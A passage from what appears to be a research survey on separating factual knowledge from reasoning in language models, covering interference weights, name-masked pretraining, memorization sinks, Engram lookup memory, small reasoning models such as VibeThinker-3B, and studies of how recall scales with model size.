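Turner and colleagues found this kind of side effect when the model was spelling "ACETYLCHOLINE" and had reached "IN". The correct next token is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favored "utions". The model can't have memorized that pair, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this connection an interference weight, an accident of fitting so many words into so little space.

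To find others, they calculated the direct connections between the model's tokens, positions, internal features and outputs, about 331 million in all. They measured how much each connection changed the output probabilities and whether removing it would raise or lower the loss. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was harmful, but its effect was only about a thousandth of that of the strongest connections from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed it. The other harmful connections were also weak, with effects at least ten times smaller than those of the strongest connections, which were helpful.

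Deleting the 70% of connections with the smallest effects raised the loss by only 0.01 (in natural-log units), so they contributed little to the model's performance. But the deletion did not improve the model overall, and this kind of deletion would be difficult to carry out in a real network. Each connection is a product of several of the model's matrices, and the same weights contribute to many connections, so no edit to the weights removes just one.

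The study did not compare harmful connections with memorized passages, so the two may overlap in larger models. It does show that a network can contain harmful connections that correspond to nothing in its training data. Some of the noise that LASER deletes may be of this kind, although nobody has tested that.

### Which gains are real

The table sorts the results by what happened to reasoning and to knowledge, including two from earlier experiments.

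| Outcome | Evidence | What happened to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improved | Deletion Tuning, on mathematics | Little sign of loss |
| Reasoning improved only in some conditions | LASER, on GSM8K with one or two examples | Some rare facts became easier to recall |
| Reasoning largely unchanged | Curvature edit, on short logic problems | Fact recall fell |
| Reasoning and knowledge both fell | Heavy pruning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | Fact recall fell to zero |
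| Reasoning not measured | *Digital Metabolism* | The model stopped recalling 15 facts |

No study here shows a language model losing a measurable amount of true knowledge and then reasoning better on tasks that weren't used to choose the edit. Deletion Tuning comes closest to showing the improvement in reasoning, but it preserves knowledge. The curvature edit does remove knowledge, without clearly improving reasoning. This gap in the evidence is partly because few researchers have looked. LASER and Deletion Tuning were attempts to raise scores, and the one study that set out to improve reasoning by forgetting did not measure reasoning.

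## Training models that store knowledge apart from reasoning

Removing knowledge from trained models has usually damaged other abilities or left much of the knowledge in place. Several groups have instead tried to separate knowledge from reasoning during training. Some hide facts from the model, some store memorized content in separate weights, and some train a small model mainly to solve problems. Their results suggest that reading and problem solving need far fewer stored facts than an ordinary language model contains. However, they don't show that a model can learn to reason without knowledge, because the small models that reason best learned from larger ones.

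### Hiding the names

A model cannot memorize where Barack Obama was born if his name never appears in its training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organizations and products with placeholders such as PERSON74 before pretraining. Each placeholder keeps its meaning within a document but may stand for someone else in another, so the model can follow who did what without learning anything lasting about PERSON74. Numbers, dates and ordinary words stayed in the text. The name-detection software missed 10% to 13% of the names.

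When someone uses the finished model, the same software hides the names in the question and in any text supplied with it. A last step puts the real names back into the answer.

Cohen and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters in pairs, one on the original text and one on the text without names. They then fine-tuned both on each benchmark's training questions. The table shows the scores of one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens.

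| Task | Ordinary model | Model without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts), closed-book | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages), closed-book | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, open-book | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| SQuAD, open-book | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| FEVER (checking claims against evidence) | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

Fact recall almost disappeared, while reading and common sense improved. Hiding the names would make most closed-book questions impossible for any model, since a question about where PERSON74 was born can't be answered without knowing who that is. But Cohen and colleagues also list a closed-book score for a model given the real names, and it is only 2.9%. This suggests that the model lacks the facts, although the score with hidden names is also 2.9%, so they may not have measured the two separately.

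The reading scores may have improved partly because placeholders make some questions easier. If a passage mentions only one place, and its name has become GPE861 (GPE is the label for countries, cities and states), a model can answer a question about where something happened by finding the only GPE label. Cohen and colleagues also took an ordinary model and trained it further on text without names. Its average score on factual questions with supplied evidence rose from 43.1% to 46.8%, about three-quarters of the way to the 48.1% of a model trained without names from the start. Its closed-book score fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%, so most of the improvement in reading did not depend on losing the facts. It may have come from practice with placeholders, or just from the extra training.

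None of the tests involves mathematics or long chains of logic. The closest is StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require unstated intermediate steps. The model without names scored 71.6% on it and the ordinary model 66.7%. But in one published example, the software mistook "microwave" for a product name and replaced it with "PRODUCT195". The model then correctly answered "no" when asked whether a PRODUCT195 would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. It couldn't have used what it had learned about microwaves, so it either guessed or relied on text supplied with the question.

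The model without names was also better at using a search tool. On Natural Questions it searched 56% of the time, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and it gave unsupported answers less often (13.2% against 21.5%). This is encouraging for the idea of a reasoning core that looks up its facts. But the topic to look up is stated in each of these questions, so they don't test whether a model with little knowledge would notice that it needs a fact the question doesn't mention.

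### Neurons set aside for repeated text

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained the model on all the text and tried to store repeated passages in neurons that they could later delete. They first split each MLP's neurons into two groups, so that repeated passages updated only the "memory" neurons and all other text updated only the "general" neurons. The general neurons then learned nothing from the repeated passages, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. Deleting the memory neurons made it worse still, because the two groups had been trained together and the general neurons had adjusted to the presence of the memory neurons.

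Memorization sinks avoid both problems. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of each MLP's neurons are shared and learn from all text, and the other 30% are sinks. Each passage has an identification number that switches on the same 30% or so of the sinks every time the passage appears. The other sinks are switched off.

A sink neuron that helps store one story is off during about 70% of the other passages, so those passages cannot overwrite what it stores. Because every passage changes the shared neurons, a memory stored there fades between repetitions, and storage gradually shifts to the sinks. The shared neurons also don't come to depend on any particular sink, because different passages switch on different ones.

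Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times, and 20,000 stories that appeared once. After they deleted the sinks, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model, but it kept some of its memorization. Its error on the repeated stories rose from almost nothing to about 66% of that of a model that had not memorized them. They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a broader mix of text. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in error between repeated and new stories, and the models still predicted new stories well.

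The experiments measured only how well the models predict text, so they don't show what happens to reasoning when the sinks are removed. The larger models were trained on no more than 2 billion tokens and probably had little reasoning ability to lose.

Separating repeated passages is also easier than separating facts. The capital of France appears in thousands of differently worded documents, each with its own number. All of them would train the shared neurons, so those neurons would probably store the fact. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that numbering documents by topic could isolate whole subjects, but the sinks might then also absorb the reasoning those documents teach.

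### A lookup table for common phrases

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a third design, Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It is unrelated to the AI Engram formula for unlearning. Engram adds a very large table of learned vectors to a language model, and the model looks up short phrases in that table.

At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters, and computes addresses in the table from each sequence. There are far more possible phrases than table entries, so different phrases can share an entry. Engram therefore looks up eight entries for each sequence, since two phrases are unlikely to share all eight. It joins the results into one vector, from which two learned matrices produce a key k and a value v. A gate then decides how much of the value to use:

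α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here σ, as in Deletion Tuning, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, h is the model's current vector at that position, and d is the length of h. The model rescales h and k to a standard size before multiplying them, then adds roughly αv to its current vector. For example, the phrase "the Milky Way" retrieves the same entries in an article about galaxies and in one about chocolate bars. If the stored vector suits the galaxy, h · k / √d might be 3 in the first article and −3 in the second, so the model would use about 95% of v in the first and 5% in the second.

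Cheng and colleagues compared three mixture-of-experts models trained on the same 262 billion tokens, each using 3.8 billion parameters per token. The first had 26.7 billion parameters in total and no table. The second was the same size but had fewer experts and a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The third had a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
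|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (fact recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (fact recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BigBench-Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The table improved performance on BigBench-Hard more than on fact recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table reducing the work of the early layers. An ordinary model needs about six layers to combine the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a single meaning. If a lookup supplies part of that meaning, the early layers can start on other things sooner. In support of this, they found that activity in layer 5 of the model with the smaller table was most similar to activity in about layer 12 of the model without a table.

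Enlarging the table raised scores on BigBench-Hard and GSM8K again, but the MATH score stayed the same and the HumanEval score fell. Cheng and colleagues think the larger table needed more training. In separate tests with a fixed total size, moving about a fifth to a quarter of the spare parameters (those the model doesn't use on a given token) from experts to the table worked best. Moving too many left the model with too little capacity for computation.

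Cheng and colleagues also switched the table off in the trained model, which then kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual benchmarks but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They focused on these two extremes because the rest of the model had never run without the table, which could make results on mixed tasks noisy. The effect on reasoning is therefore unclear.

The factual scores don't prove that the facts were in the table either. Without the table, the model's TriviaQA score fell to about 15%, which is 29% of its original score. A 4-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on the same text without a table scored 33%, so the rest of the larger model had evidently come to rely on the table for something it could have learned to do itself. That could be storing facts, but the table might only help the model recognize "Alexander the Great", with later layers supplying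 what is known about him. In that case, removing the table would leave those facts in the model but make them harder to retrieve.

*EngramEdit* (2026) shows that such a table can at least hold new facts. It changed 2,000 facts in a model with this kind of memory by updating 9,253 table entries, fewer than five per fact on average. Recall of a changed fact depended mainly on the updates made for that fact, and disabling them reversed the edit. But the original entries stayed in use, so the test doesn't show where the model stores the facts it learned in pretraining.

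Other models have similar lookup memories, including LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, according to *NGM* (2026). Adding one does not always help reasoning. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B with and without an Engram-style memory on biology and chemistry problems. The memory raised Qwen3-8B's score for putting laboratory steps in exactly the right order from 39% to 43%. But when Qwen3-8B was also fine-tuned, the version with a memory scored 39% on questions about laboratory procedures, while the version without one scored 60%. The Qwen models were originally trained without a lookup memory, which may be why the results are less consistent than DeepSeek's.

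### Small models trained mainly to solve problems

A model can also store relatively little knowledge because it is small and trained mainly to solve problems. *HRM-Text* describes a model with 1 billion parameters that was trained only on pairs of instructions and responses, and only to predict the responses. The model passes its vectors repeatedly through two modules, with three updates of a fast module for each update of a slow one, so it performs more steps of computation than most models of its size.

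The table compares it with three public models and with an ordinary transformer that the same team trained on the same data using the same total computation.

| Model | Training tokens (trillions) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary transformer 1B | 0.17 | 75.1 | 48.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
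| OLMo 3 7B | 6 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |

HRM-Text leads in mathematics but not on MMLU, which fits the idea that reasoning needs less data and less space than knowledge. But the ordinary 1-billion-parameter transformer did about as well in mathematics as the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so much of the result comes from the choice of training data and method. HRM-Text's design also raised the MMLU score by 7.5 points, nearly as much as it raised the mathematics scores, so it did not improve reasoning by sacrificing knowledge. The training data included rewritten Wikipedia text, so it had not been stripped of facts.

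*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme contrast. The model has 3 billion parameters and specializes in problems whose answers a program can check. The next table compares it with a model of similar size and two of the leading models it was built to rival. IMO-AnswerBench, like AIME, tests competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science.

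| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B matched a model more than 200 times its size on AIME but scored 12 points lower on GPQA-Diamond. It also beat Qwen3.5-4B easily in mathematics and programming, yet scored lower on GPQA-Diamond. If all these scores depended on a single general ability, the model that was better at mathematics should have been at least as good at science.

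Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that solving checkable problems relies on a limited set of reusable operations, such as searching for a solution, checking constraints and correcting mistakes, which training can compress into few parameters. World knowledge, in their view, needs many parameters however good the training is, because it has to cover an enormous number of separate facts and concepts.

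GPQA-Diamond is an imperfect test of the second half of this hypothesis because it requires reasoning as well as knowledge. The previous 1.5-billion-parameter VibeThinker scored only 46.7% on GPQA, and *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) suggested that small models may be limited in how much general knowledge they can handle. The next version had twice as many parameters and scored 23.5 points higher, but better training in reasoning probably accounts for some of that gain. A test of plain recall would better measure how much knowledge a model holds.

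### How stored knowledge grows with size

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built such a test from 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. One fairly hard question asks when Taiwan's National Pingtung University of Education was founded. A model can't work out the year by reasoning, so it has to store it. Li cites earlier estimates that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so the number of facts a model can hold should grow roughly in proportion to its size.

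Scores on the test grow more slowly, because each successive level covers rarer facts. Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Li found that each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of points. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number used per token, as expected if facts are stored in experts that are inactive most of the time.

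Li also tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Under the "densing law" proposed earlier, capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, which Li calculated should raise recall at a fixed size by about 1.3 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Reasoning at a fixed size, however, has improved a great deal. Among the 3-billion-parameter models that Xu and colleagues compared, SmolLM3 scored 41.0% on AIME 2026 and VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3%.

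Benjamin and Lawrence found serious errors in the first version of Li's paper after rerunning its code. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers. According to the paper, a model's score on each level could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more. Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 questions ambiguous or wrong, including many about researchers who share a name with someone else in the field.

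These errors mattered most for the paper's estimates of the size of closed models. The first version inverted the trend between score and size:

N = 10^((A − β)/α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the score, and α and β describe the trend line. With its value of α = 0.147, a score just 0.05 higher more than doubles the estimated size. Raising the small models' scores made the trend line too flat, which exaggerated the estimates for large models. After correcting both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and they do not trust that figure either.

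The two findings relevant here held up. Recall still rose with model size, though the link was weaker, with size explaining about 82% of the variation once small models could score below zero. None of their checks showed improvement over time. They add that this doesn't refute the densing law in general, since its proponents never meant it to cover recall of rare facts. Li's revised version uses 1,311 of the questions, no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, and gives only a range for each closed model, extending about threefold in either direction.

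In a much larger survey, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) also found that larger models store more facts, but that even large models lack most rare ones. They wrote questions about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked each question eight times in Arabic and in English. They counted a fact as unknown if fewer than 25% of a model's answers were right. By this measure, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown to five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, depending on the model and language.

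Going from the 12-billion-parameter to the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. The number of known facts grew by a factor of 1.7 to 2, while the model grew by a factor of 2.6. Letting the smaller version reason before answering helped less, raising its share to 9.0% in Arabic and 11.7% in English. The survey covers facts that are probably rare in most training data, so the figures would be higher for better-known subjects.

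Together, these results support the capacity argument for a cognitive core. Better training has enabled small models to solve much harder problems, but recalling many more rare facts still takes a larger model. A developer willing to leave those facts out can therefore use far fewer parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model could still store 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is plenty of room for the common knowledge that reasoning may need.

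### What small reasoners learn from large ones

One objection is that VibeThinker-3B learned to reason with help from other models. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which was already pretrained, and trained it on solutions from "strong teacher models". They kept several solutions to each problem so that it would learn different methods. It practised on problems by trial and error only after this training. The training data for HRM-Text also included solutions that reasoning models had written, without their long chains of thought. If the teachers needed broad knowledge to discover these methods, the small models benefited from that knowledge without having to store it.

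This objection refutes the claim that a model can acquire reasoning without knowledge, but a model may still be able to use reasoning without storing much knowledge. Karpathy needs only the second claim to be true, since his plan already relies on large models as teachers.

A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that competition mathematics and programming problems don't test whether a model notices which unstated facts matter. They state nearly everything the solver needs apart from a body of standard techniques, and a program can check the answers. VibeThinker-3B did not simply memorize such problems. Xu and colleagues tested it on LeetCode contests held in April and May 2026, shortly before they published their report, and 123 of its 128 first attempts passed. But those contests covered only programming. The model's weaker score on GPQA-Diamond suggests that its advantage shrinks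 when problems depend on specialist knowledge.

The pairs of models that Cohen and colleagues trained would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could train both models in a pair on the same mathematics problems, using a simple program to generate and check them so that no teacher model passes on its knowledge. If the model without names learned as quickly and reached the same score, then learning that kind of reasoning would not require facts about particular people and places. It might still require general knowledge, since hiding names leaves most of that in place.

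### Why an ordinary model is different

Designers chose where memories should go in a model with memorization sinks or an Engram table. An ordinary model has no designated place for them, and training may have stored them in weights that the model also uses for other purposes.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on ordinary models before they introduced sinks. They trained one model on repeated stories and another on repeated strings of random tokens attached to stories. They then used two existing methods to try to find and switch off the neurons responsible. Removing the stories damaged the model's general ability more than removing the random strings did. The random strings resemble the noise images that curvature cuts removed fairly cleanly from small vision networks, but most of what a language model recites is ordinary prose, like the stories.

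They also study a simplified two-layer network that can store a passage either by reusing the features it already has for understanding language or by using separate ones. They prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent does not settle on the separate features. This is because it tends to find solutions with small weights, and reusing existing features requires smaller changes. An edit that removes the passage then has to disturb features that the network needs for other text.

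Cohen and colleagues had limited success converting an ordinary model. After they trained it further on text without names, it still kept 84% of its closed-book score. This is unsurprising, because preventing a model from learning a fact is different from removing the fact later, and the new text did not train the model to erase what it had already learned.

Editing an ordinary model could still work, since Ghosal and colleagues tried only two methods on a small model, and neither was the curvature edit. A direct comparison would train two models on the same text, one with sinks and one without, then delete the sinks from the first and apply the curvature edit to the second until both recited equally little of that text. If the edited model then did as well on logic and arithmetic as the one trained with sinks, there would be little reason to train models with sinks.
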